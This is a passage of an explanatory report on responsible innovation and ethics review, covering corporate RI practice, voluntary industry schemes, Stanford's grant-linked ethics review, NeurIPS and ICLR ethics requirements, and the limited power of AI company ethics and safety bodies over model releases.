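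The labs' achievements included training programmes, ethics guidelines and gender equality plans. These may do a lot of good, but they are also the sort of formal structure that Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to adopt for the sake of appearances. To tell the difference, someone would have to follow the guidelines into a project and see what happened, which few people have done. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot project that surveyed and interviewed researchers, started from the observation that little empirical work had examined whether RI training changes design practices.

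Defenders of responsible innovation are right that poor implementation does not discredit the idea, but it does count against the policies. A funder that issues a requirement knows roughly how busy researchers are and what universities reward. If the requirement works only with committed leaders, spare time and several years of patience, the funder has to supply those things or expect a poor result.

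### Four questions to ask

Four questions help to tell a serious exercise from box-ticking, whether it is a grant applicant's RI plan or the impact statement that an AI conference asks for. Answering "no" to the first or "nobody" to the second is enough to show that the exercise is box-ticking.

1. **Could it have changed a decision?** The people running the exercise should be able to name the decision and say when it will be final. The counselling team could still change which data it used. The consumer-products team had little time left to act on a new plan.
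2. **Who could act on the result?** This has to be a person or body with authority over the work, as EPSRC had over the balloon. A project officer whose only task is to tick a box doesn't qualify.
3. **Who paid for it?** Payment includes working hours. If nobody received extra time or gave up another duty, the exercise will probably shrink to whatever fits into a spare afternoon.
4. **Did anyone publish the result?** Outsiders can then compare the advice with what the organisation did, as they can with ARIA's letters about the sea-ice experiment. A published list of meetings would not allow that comparison.

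## What did companies do when no funder required it?

A company that pays for its own research needs no grant, so no funder requires it to consider the consequences. Its managers may still do so because they care, or because customers might complain or a regulator might step in. Most research and innovation takes place in private companies, so if responsible innovation happens only when a public funder asks for it, most new technology will be developed without it.

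### What technology companies already did

*Innovating Responsibly in ICT for Ageing* (Chatfield, Iatridis and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 30 people in 11 European countries. All had worked, mostly in senior jobs, for companies whose information technology was meant to help people stay healthy and independent. Only seven knew anything about RRI beforehand, and one interviewee said the term was familiar "because I've read your material!"

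As with the keyword searches of grant proposals, a missing label does not mean the practice was missing. Once the interviewers had explained the idea, all 30 people could name something their company did that fitted it. Only four suggested that their company gave such matters little or no attention.

Every interviewee saw the need to involve the people who would use the product. Companies held focus groups, sent questionnaires and watched people at work, and one large company had a unit to organise this. More than half of the interviewees also described internal rules of some kind, ranging from ethics approval for studies to a department for corporate social responsibility (CSR).

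Far fewer companies considered long-term effects, and eight interviewees said their company did not consider them at all. Six companies, all of them large, had fairly well-developed procedures, such as environmental policies and long-term risk assessments. Most of the others seemed unsure what an assessment would involve. One manager said the company had more than 100,000 customers and could hardly check that they all used its software reasonably.

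Many interviewees believed their work was already responsible because their products helped people. This was reasonable, since an alarm for elderly people who fall is a good thing to make, but the belief also lets a company skip the question of purpose. The heat-patch team could say just as sincerely that it was helping farm workers without ever asking about shade.

The main obstacles were money and time. Consulting people is expensive, and interviewees feared that competitors would reach the market first. One project manager recalled that companies used to have years to develop a new product but now had to work much faster, and worried that RRI would cause delays.

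Money was also the main reason companies did any of this. One company charged customers according to how much they used its software, so it lost income if they found the software unhelpful. Its representative said the consultation had "nothing to do with a code of ethics". About a third of the interviewees also gave less commercial reasons, such as protecting the environment or doing good in the world.

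*Ethics in corporate research and development* (Stahl, Chatfield and colleagues, 2019) added focus groups at 14 companies, ten of them small or medium-sized. The sessions lasted three to four hours and included developers and project workers, who might have been franker than their bosses. But the results were similar enough to those from the interviews that the paper combined the two.

The companies mostly dealt with problems they expected to face soon, such as data protection, unhappy customers and new regulations. They did not explicitly consider whether their products might put people out of work or whether their algorithms might be biased. Many trusted the market to punish bad behaviour. One focus group participant said, "A company that acts irresponsibly won't be around very long."

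I doubt that. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades. Companies lose sales much faster when they harm customers than when they harm anyone else, and the people harmed may not be customers. If the heat patch gives farm workers a rash but the growers are buying it, the company could do well for quite a while.

These findings probably make industry look better than it is. The researchers found the companies through existing contacts, and all of them worked on health and wellbeing, a field likely to attract people who want to help. The invitation also came with a description of RRI, so interviewees had time to think of good examples.

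Other researchers are more positive about large companies. *The Approach of the Business Sector to Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI)* (Inzelt and Csonka, 2017) concludes that large European companies cover several features of RRI well. *Responsible Research and Innovation in Industry* (Martinuzzi, Blok et al., 2018) summarises a commentary in which members of a European association of industrial research managers argue that company practice is more mature than it first appears. The managers have an obvious interest in saying so, but the interviews partly support their claim. The companies with the best procedures were all large, and hardly anyone called those procedures RRI.

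### Customers instead of the public

*Lessons for Responsible Innovation in the Business Context* (Lubberink, Blok and colleagues, 2017), a broader survey, also found that companies mainly listen to their customers. The survey began with 1,210 publications and kept 72 that reported useful evidence from companies. Only 12 of these were about responsible innovation. The rest covered two related ideas, social innovation and sustainable innovation, because so few people had studied responsible innovation in business.

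In these 72 articles, companies usually consulted customers and users, and sometimes suppliers or universities. Few involved the general public. Companies brought in outsiders to fill gaps in their knowledge, such as how to recycle a certain plastic, and did not ask them for help with moral dilemmas. Their worries about the future were mainly that people would reject the product or that they lacked the knowledge to make it. Only a few articles described attempts to reduce the risk of harm from the product.

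The exceptions included one company that gave consumers an official role in its organisation and others that let outsiders vote on ideas. But the reviewers were looking for practices that could help companies innovate responsibly, and more than two-thirds of the articles were case studies, which tend to feature interesting companies. If even these articles report little discussion of ethics with outsiders, such discussion is probably rarer still in ordinary companies.

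Gurzawska's later study, *Responsible innovation in business* (2021), looked at how companies check their own innovation. It drew on interviews with 18 representatives of companies and business organisations, in industries such as drugs, energy, electronics and cars, and with six outside experts. The table shows how many of the 24 interviewees linked each topic with responsible innovation.

| Topic | Interviewees who raised it |
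|---|---|
| Environmental responsibility | 20 |
| Anticipation and reflection, including assessments and guidelines | 19 |
| Stakeholders, such as employees, customers and communities | 16 |
| Public engagement | 1 |
| Open access | 0 |
| Responsiveness and adapting to change | 0 |

Companies redesign and cancel products all the time, often faster than a university could, so the last line doesn't mean that these companies never changed course. But nobody mentioned the ability to change course as part of being responsible, which suggests that they associated it with sales or engineering.

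When Gurzawska asked who evaluated innovation, 17 interviewees described checks inside the company and six described checks by outsiders. In large companies, the staff who evaluated innovation mostly worked on corporate social responsibility, sustainability or risk, an arrangement similar to ethics teams in AI companies. One expert said that corporate responsibility units lack the power to influence a company's strategy. An interviewee from one company said that it moved resources to its core activities in hard economic times, leaving little for compliance and reporting.

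A representative of a large electronics company saw no need to involve outsiders in assessing a product's impact, because customers would judge the product anyway. But customers can do this only after the product is on sale, which is another case of Collingridge's dilemma.

Drug companies were different because the law requires them to get an ethics committee's approval for research on people, so an outsider can stop a trial before it starts. Like a university's committee, though, this committee may not address the drug's price or who will be able to get it.

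A few companies had given their internal rules some force. Gurzawska mentions bonuses for employees who meet responsibility targets and, at one company, penalties for those who ignore the evaluation process. Bonuses at least give busy managers a reason to care, but they are subject to Goodhart's law, like the funder's count of meetings.

### Trade secrets

Some of RI's demands conflict with how companies make money. Blok and Lemmens (2015), in *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation*, call the demand for openness "highly naive". A company profits from an innovation partly because it knows something its competitors don't. If it invites outsiders in early and tells them everything, it may lose the advantage that made the research worth paying for.

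Suppose a company takes over the heat patch and discovers that a cheap pair of sensors predicts collapse much better than one expensive sensor. If it explains this at a public meeting, a competitor could copy the idea before the patch goes on sale. In practice, companies manage this risk by deciding what to share, when and with whom, which Lubberink and colleagues call "selective openness".

The conflict is real, but narrower than Blok and Lemmens suggest. Farm workers don't need to know how the sensors work to say who should see the alarm, or whether a supervisor would punish them for resting. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish the design, but a company could easily use it as a poor excuse not to ask workers those questions.

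Some secrets also matter more to outsiders than others. Blok and Lemmens point out that a company may gain by widening the gap between what it knows and what others know, because it can then attract investors or public support by claiming abilities its product doesn't yet have. If the patch misses a third of cases, the workers badly need to know, but the company has a motive to keep quiet. The argument that openness is unrealistic therefore also supports giving someone, perhaps an inspector bound to confidentiality, the right to see what the company knows.

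Outsiders have their own reasons to stay away. A campaign group that helps design a product will share the blame if it turns out badly, and may lose its supporters' trust by working with a company it used to criticise.

Even wide consultation can leave out the people who are later harmed. Many groups took part in developing biofuels, which looked renewable and less polluting. Then farmers switched to growing crops for fuel, food prices rose, and poorer countries suffered most. Blok and Lemmens use this case to show how limited foresight is, but it also suggests that the choice of participants matters.

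Vincent Blok co-wrote this critique as well as the review of 72 articles and the 2018 summary of industry studies, so their agreement about openness is less independent than it looks.

### Money already spent

Responsiveness raises a different difficulty. Blok and Lemmens argue that the investor has to make the investment decision alone because no one else carries the financial risk. Outsiders who won't share the losses can advise on the decision but can't have an equal say in it.

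This is a better description of company law than of risk. Workers who wear a faulty heat patch could die, a bigger loss than any the investors face. But workers have no formal say in the company unless a law, a union or a large customer gives them one.

Money that a company has already spent makes changing course harder still. Say the company has spent €5 million on a patch that sends readings to the growers' dashboard. It then learns that workers will wear only a patch that keeps the reading on their arm. Redesigning it would cost another €1 million. In theory the company should compare only future costs and income, because the €5 million is gone either way.

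In practice, the managers who approved the dashboard would have to admit a mistake, and the growers may refuse to pay for a patch without a dashboard. Stahl and colleagues suggest that companies respond slowly to problems partly because they are reluctant to write off their investment, though they didn't measure this. Lubberink and colleagues also cite bureaucracy, resistance to change and, particularly in small companies, a lack of money to make changes.

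Some companies argue that they should launch a product and improve it afterwards, because nobody can foresee every problem. Collingridge might have agreed about a confusing menu, which a software company can fix overnight at little cost. The argument is much weaker if the first mistake injures people or if other businesses quickly come to depend on the product.

Reduced forms of anticipation and reflexivity fit into business more easily. A company already tries to predict lawsuits and falling sales, so it can treat anticipation as part of risk management. Reflexivity costs little money but can be uncomfortable. Lubberink and colleagues warn that innovators may take a grant, a prize or users' gratitude as proof that a product works. The grateful users may be the ones it happened to work for.

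### Voluntary reports on nanomaterials

Interviews depend on what people choose to say about their employers. A voluntary scheme that lists its participants is a better test, because anyone can count them.

In the 2000s, regulators wanted to know more about nanomaterials, whose tiny particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Companies were already selling them, and often only the companies knew what they were making and in what quantities. In 2006, Britain's environment department opened a two-year voluntary reporting scheme, which received about a dozen submissions. Britain did not follow it with a compulsory register, though France introduced one in 2013.

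The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried next, in January 2008. It asked companies to send the information they already had and provided an optional form. Companies could also join an "in-depth" programme to run new tests on their materials. The aim was a "firmer scientific foundation for regulatory decisions", according to EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009).

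By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials, and seven more companies had promised to. Four had agreed to take part in the in-depth programme. Technology Law Source (2009), a law firm's blog, reported these figures and called the response "lukewarm, at best".

Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) says the program covered less than 10% of the more than 1,000 nanomaterials that EPA thought companies were probably producing commercially. The environmental group was critical of the voluntary approach, but it took these figures from EPA's own report. According to EPOnline's *EDF* (2009), the group also complained that the submissions contained very little safety data and that companies had withheld much of the information from the public as confidential.

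EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* page listed the participants, including two companies that had submitted information but kept their names confidential. They can't have joined to impress the public, so perhaps they wanted a good relationship with the regulator or thought joining was right.

Their competitors had little reason to follow them, because companies lost nothing by staying out. Reporting took staff time and might reveal a trade secret or attract awkward questions. It was riskiest for companies with worrying test results, and companies that had done no tests had little to report.

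EPA concluded that the programme "can be considered successful", but that many of the gaps in health and safety data remained. It began to consider using its legal powers to fill them. In 2017, nine years after it first asked companies to volunteer information, it issued a rule that required them to report certain nanomaterials.

### Responsible Care

Companies that join a scheme may not behave better afterwards, and the best-known test of whether they do comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry's reputation collapsed. By the end of the decade the main US trade association had adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, safety and talking to local communities. Every member had to commit to it, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they complied, and the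 association did not expel those that fell short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), comparing the association's members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the reports that US law requires factories to file on how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year. Large plants naturally release more, so they compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type.

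They found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than other companies, and may have improved more slowly.

The likely explanation is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the companies its organizers least want. If nobody checks compliance, a dirty company and a clean one get the same badge. The dirty company gains more because its reputation is worse, and it can postpone the expensive work of cleaning up. The clean company gains little and risks being associated with worse ones. Pledges to governments may attract a different mix of AI companies, but the signatories are not a random sample either.

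Other explanations are possible. Companies join a trade association for many reasons, including lobbying, and big polluters may have more reason to lobby. The companies also reported their own emissions. If Responsible Care made its members count their pollution more carefully, they would look worse on paper without polluting more.

Later work by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger had more mixed results. In a 2013 study, they found that plants in the programme released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside it, but in a separate study they found that the programme reduced accidents. The difference makes some sense, because an explosion kills a company's own workers and wrecks its plant, whereas steady pollution mostly harms other people. A voluntary code may work better when it helps companies do something that already serves their interests.

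Both studies use data from before the association began requiring outside auditors to certify its members, so they show how Responsible Care worked when companies largely judged themselves, but not whether certification improved it.

### What voluntary action can do

There is still a reasonable case for voluntary schemes. They can start quickly. EPA had information on 123 materials within a year, eight years before it had a compulsory rule. Companies also know their products better than a regulator does, particularly when the technology is new and few outsiders understand it.

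Voluntary standards sometimes become law. In the 1910s American engineers wrote a common code for building steam boilers, which often exploded, and states and cities later made it compulsory. The code's definite technical requirements helped, because an inspector can measure the thickness of a boiler plate much more easily than a company's commitment to reflexivity.

Many of the people Chatfield and colleagues interviewed wanted some kind of instruction, but they disagreed about whether it should be law or guidance. One vice-president said without guidelines "we guess". Clear rules can also protect a careful company from competitors who save money by being careless, which guidance can't do.

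In 2020 the British Standards Institution published PAS 440, a free guide to responsible innovation for companies. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, sponsored it. The guide encourages companies to consider the likely benefits and harms of a new product, talk to the people it might affect, and return to these questions as development continues. Its advice is close to the AREA framework, but in language a product manager is more likely to recognise.

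Evidence that PAS 440 has changed products is hard to find, partly because it offers guidance and sets no requirements that an auditor could certify, so there are no certificates to count. A company can follow it closely without telling anyone, or download it and never use it. Better evidence would be a named product that a company redesigned or dropped after using the guide.

PAS 440 may well help a small company that wants to act responsibly but doesn't know where to start. The guide is free, but following it takes time, and the interviewees complained mainly about money and time.

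## How has ethics review fared in AI research and AI companies?

Most AI research never goes before an ethics committee. University committees protect people who volunteer for studies, and a team that trains a model on existing data may have no volunteers. Under US federal rules, these committees also should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

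Stanford University and the AI conference NeurIPS tried to fill this gap in 2020. Stanford reviewed projects before the research began and tied the review to grant money, while NeurIPS asked authors to write about the consequences of their work after finishing it.

### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began with grants from HAI, the university's own AI institute. A team can't have its money until the review is over. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, set out the steps:

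1. Along with the grant proposal, the researchers submit a statement, usually a page or more, on the harm their project could do to society, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. They also explain what they will do about it.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the full panel discusses the most worrying cases.
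4. Every team gets comments. Some teams have to reply, and the exchange goes on until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, advises against funding.
5. HAI makes the final decision and releases the money.

According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange with the panel takes one to two weeks. Some early applicants named a risk and argued it was unlikely, so the organisers also began to ask for specific countermeasures.

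In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41. In 26 of the small projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

The organisers then asked the small projects' lead researchers what difference the review had made. Researchers from 23 of the 35 projects answered, and 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%.

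The follow-up interviews are more useful because the interviewers asked for specifics. Of 16 people interviewed, four could name something they had changed. One had changed how the team worked with local experts, and another the project's approach to privacy and possible misuse. An engineer's team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Bernstein and colleagues count this as a change, although the engineer said only that "we might flip our whole research approach". Six more people expected the review to shape their work later. One researcher said the panel's advice about data came too late because the team had already collected the data.

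Four in 16 is a modest result, but it compares well with the synthetic biology centre in Bristol, where years of work by resident social scientists produced very few examples. Stanford's review also required each team to write only a page or so and perhaps exchange a few emails. However, the figures come from the people who designed the review, and there was no comparison group. A few researchers had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of the review, so they may have been unusually ready to change.

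Some of the changes were stronger than others. A team building AI tutors promised to design them on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room, which makes it harder for a school to replace teachers with them. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, similar to the heat patch, and knew that oppressive employers might use it to spy on people. When the panel asked for specific protections, the team explained how it would protect its data and promised to describe the sensor's privacy features in every paper. The panel accepted this, although employers can ignore what the papers say.

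The panel approved every project, but it was more than a rubber stamp. It withheld the money while most plans were still open to change, and researchers took that seriously. One engineer said the team had spent two hours thinking up "bad ways of using this technology" because it didn't want the panel to catch it out. However, the panel sees a project only after HAI has decided it wants to fund the work. As with SPICE, the funder has already accepted the project's purpose by then.

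Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. Biased data or results came up in 80% of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic, and realised that someone could use its software to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The researchers consulted federal policymakers and companies, decided existing guidance was inadequate, and asked the panel for more help. The panel's organisers then developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

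### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS had a different kind of leverage, because a paper there can make a young researcher's career. In 2020 it required all authors to include a statement on the "broader impact" of their work, good and bad.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 10% of all papers and 25% of theoretical papers effectively opted out, which the rules allowed. The statements also contained more words about benefits and strengths than about harms and limitations.

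*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a closer reading of 300 statements. Efficiency was the most common topic, appearing in 30% of them. Bias came up in 24% and privacy in 19%, but effects on jobs in only 6%. Some authors used the section to advertise their method's technical advantages. Others added a short warning at the end. One team noted that any method of its kind might have military uses and that "our work is no exception".

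The conference had given authors little reason to do better. It said on one page of its instructions that it would not reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, and on another that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. In a survey of 50 researchers, most said they spent less than two hours on the statement.

The Stanford engineer's team also spent two hours, so effort alone doesn't explain the difference. That team was still planning its project and expected a panel to read what it wrote and reply, whereas a NeurIPS author was describing a finished project to reviewers who were mainly interested in whether the method worked.

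Some authors wrote thoughtful statements, and the first year of any requirement is likely to be rough. But in 2021 the organisers, saying authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, replaced the separate statement with a checklist that also covers matters such as whether others can reproduce the results. *FormCoach* (2025), a paper about exercise coaching, includes the rules in its appendix. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "NA" and add a sentence or two of explanation. A paper without the checklist is rejected before review.

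The checklist permits a "no" to its question about positive and negative impacts. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "no" and explains that it briefly mentions a benefit but does not address any harms. This answer is at least honest and quicker to read than a paragraph of filler, but it passes the checklist without anyone having to think about harm.

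### What happens after a reviewer objects

In 2020 NeurIPS also began allowing reviewers to flag papers for ethics specialists to examine. These reviews had more force than the statements. In 2021 the conference accepted several papers only on condition that their authors change them, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

Other conferences adopted similar flags. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied how authors respond to a flag once the conference no longer has any power over them. They used ICLR, another leading AI conference, because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. ICLR reviewers flagged 107 submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. The researchers found 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each.

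| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a new paragraph on limitations | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The last group includes teams that removed names from their data, sought consent or added safety tests. Even 17% may overstate the effect of the flags, since a team can change its methods for other reasons.

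In 25 cases the researchers also read the full exchange between authors and reviewers. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next conference's reviewers might easily miss it. One author said the team had "decided to just cut it out completely", referring to a criticised part of the paper.

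The study would miss a team that abandoned a project because of an ethics flag, and it leaves out accepted papers, whose authors may have made real changes to get in. Still, its findings fit the pattern in research funding, where people responded while someone had power over them and mostly stopped afterwards. Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors should have to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, and that conferences should review ethics before the experiments begin. Stanford already reviews ethics before research starts, but only for researchers seeking HAI funding.

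### Five company bodies that ended

AI companies began setting up ethics boards and teams in the late 2010s, partly in response to scandals about privacy and disinformation, but several of the best known did not last.

| Body | What it could do | End |
|---|---|---|
| Google's external advisory council | Advise | April 2019, nine days after Google announced it |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Advise and publish reports | June 2022, when nine of 12 members resigned |
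| Meta's Responsible Innovation team | Advise product teams | September 2022, when Meta disbanded it |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team | Advise product teams | March 2023, in a round of layoffs |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Do safety research | May 2024, after both leaders left |

Google's council had eight members and was supposed to meet four times in 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council before it met, so the case shows how hard it is to choose members everyone will accept, but not how good the council's advice would have been.

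The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, did change a company decision. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project amid public controversy. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which the company had agreed not to add in 2019.

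Meta's team had about two dozen people, including engineers and ethicists, who looked for possible harms in new products. The company said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the organisation. An ethicist who sits with a product team may hear about problems sooner, but then reports to someone whose job is to launch the product.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to seven before the company closed it. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had warned that an image generator could harm artists by copying their styles, and that Microsoft tested the product in several countries without adopting the team's suggestions. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the concerns. The company kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules. Former members of the closed team said their job had been to show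 designers how to apply those rules.

OpenAI's Superalignment team was meant to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, not to review products. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned less than a year later and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

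None of these five bodies could stop a launch, and each depended on the company for its existence. These cases don't prove that company ethics teams always fail, because the press reports closures but rarely covers a team's ordinary work.

### Reviews that stopped something

Microsoft's sensitive-uses review has operated since 2019. Employees must report a planned use of AI if it could affect someone's access to things like jobs or credit, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The Office of Responsible AI then examines it and can require changes. Microsoft says it handled more than 900 cases by the end of 2023, almost 300 of them in that year.

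One case was a Microsoft service that imitates a person's voice from recordings. It could help people who were losing the ability to speak, but also fraudsters. Microsoft released it but requires customers to apply for access and show that the speaker has consented. In 2022 the company also withdrew features that supposedly inferred people's emotions, age or gender from their faces. Some customers were already using these features, so withdrawing them was a bigger sacrifice than cancelling a plan.

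Google has refused work too. In 2020 its cloud business considered helping a financial company use AI to decide who should get loans. According to Reuters, an internal committee turned the project down because the system might perpetuate racial and gender bias.

These examples meet the standard of a changed decision, but they are limited evidence. The companies chose which cases to talk about, and a count of 900 reviews does not include the number that ended in a refusal. The refusals mostly concern one customer or one feature, so they cost a large company little compared with refusing to release its main product.

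Still, projects had to go through these reviews, and the reviewers could reject a project or set conditions. The five closed bodies lacked this authority. Microsoft's staff also had to report sensitive projects early, whereas Axon's board could only advise the chief executive.

### How ethics staff gain influence

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. They found that engineers and managers were usually friendly, but most ethics staff could seldom require anyone to do anything, so they relied on persuasion.

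One ethics staff member had almost stopped using the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Another found out who had the most influence on a team and made sure that person was in the room. Staff also looked for sympathetic managers and tried not to take up too much of the engineers' time.

These methods often worked, particularly early in a project. They worked much less well when a product was nearly ready, which was when many teams first asked for advice. By then a serious objection would delay the launch, and managers had deadlines to meet. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

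Selling ethics as product quality makes the adviser useful to people who have already decided what they want, a drawback Stavrianakis also saw in the questions he put to laboratory scientists. Several interviewees recalled a case in which the best solution was not to use AI at all, which is hard to present as an improvement to the product.

Companies also wanted quantitative evidence. An intern at a company that made money from users' attention had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw strong enough proof. His team also had three bosses in three months, and such turnover is a common problem for people whose influence depends on knowing the right colleagues.

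When persuasion failed, employees had to decide whether to press the issue at their own risk. Promotions depended on launches and targets, so an employee who held up a product could damage their career and annoy everyone who had worked on it. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he foresaw having to become a whistleblower, with "really no protections in place". Interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and people from minorities, who were often the most committed to the work.

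The interviews may miss the worst and the best cases. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. People with a grievance may also have been more eager to talk. One of the four authors worked at Google, which could have made some interviewees more careful.

A much larger review, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), is more encouraging. It covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, testing a system for bias was often the voluntary work of one worried employee, and one company told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Later studies describe specialist jobs, regular tests and written records. At some companies, good records count towards an employee's performance targets.

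That is progress, and it partly addresses the complaint about individual risk, since a person whose job is to test for bias doesn't need courage to do it. But an employee can have a job title, a testing tool and a budget without any power to delay a launch. Deng and colleagues still found uneven support from employers, and some practitioners feared that record-keeping was turning into a compliance exercise. Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what people say they do than of what effect it has. Five of the nine authors worked at Microsoft.

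AI companies seem to deal with outsiders much as the health technology companies described earlier do. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Companies consulted people mainly to please customers or comply with rules, whereas official guidance recommends giving affected communities more say.

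People's professional backgrounds, as well as commercial pressure, can limit what ethics review catches. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who build or oversee AI systems for detecting human trafficking or supporting its victims. Many were committed to the cause, but their professions affected which dangers they noticed. For example, an investigator may look for evidence of a crime in an escort advertisement, while a support worker may worry that the software will expose someone who chose the work. Even when people recognised a problem, they sometimes put off dealing with it or addressed only part of it. An ethics team made up of one kind of expert could therefore miss a reason to stop a product, even if it had the power to do so.

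### Who can delay a frontier model?

Frontier developers also employ people to study the social effects of AI. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, for instance, has published research on how people use the company's Claude models. Such research can inform decisions about new models, but the researchers don't make those decisions.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has the clearest formal power. When the company set it up in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would have been checking his own decisions. Altman left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. In October 2025, as part of a corporate restructuring, OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee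 would keep the power to halt releases. Because of that agreement, two public officials have an interest in whether the committee continues to exist, which was never the case for Google's advisory council.

Google DeepMind's reviews have gone through internal councils led by executives. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and tell the board before going ahead. Senior insiders understand the models and can act quickly, but they are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

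Anthropic has tried to balance this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who cannot directly own shares in the company. According to Fortune's report on the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, the trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, which leaves public shareholders with almost no control. The founders lose this power if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

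This protects the board from investors who want a faster release, but it doesn't give the trustees a vote on any particular model. If they thought the chief executive was about to release something dangerous, their main remedy would be to choose directors who would overrule or replace the chief executive, and the release could easily happen first.

Employees can also limit a board's power, as they did at OpenAI. In November 2023 its board, which then answered to no shareholders, dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them apparently for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not make the company work without him. Anthropic's trustees might face the same problem if the company's staff sided with management.

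A company can also bypass a safety board. In 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board that was supposed to approve major releases. Microsoft began testing an early version of GPT-4 with some users in India before the board approved it. Microsoft denied this when the *New York Times* first asked, then confirmed it.

### What silence can tell us

No public record shows that OpenAI's committee has ever blocked a model, but that isn't enough to conclude that the committee does nothing. In late 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

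The committee may have approved everything without much thought, or it may have asked for another month of tests and got it. The company's researchers may also have fixed a problem beforehand because they knew the committee would ask about it, as the Stanford engineer's team did. Outsiders could not have told these cases apart, since even the extra tests would have appeared only as a slightly later launch date.

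In July 2025 Altman postponed releasing a model for anyone to download, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. Waiting made sense because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. OpenAI released the model in August. The postponement shows that safety concerns can delay a product at a frontier developer for at least a few weeks, but it doesn't settle whether the committee could have forced the delay on an unwilling chief executive.

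A short annual list would help a great deal. It could show how many models the committee considered, how many it delayed or approved with conditions, and whether management ever overruled it, without revealing how the models work. ARIA publishes much more than this about its sea-ice experiments.

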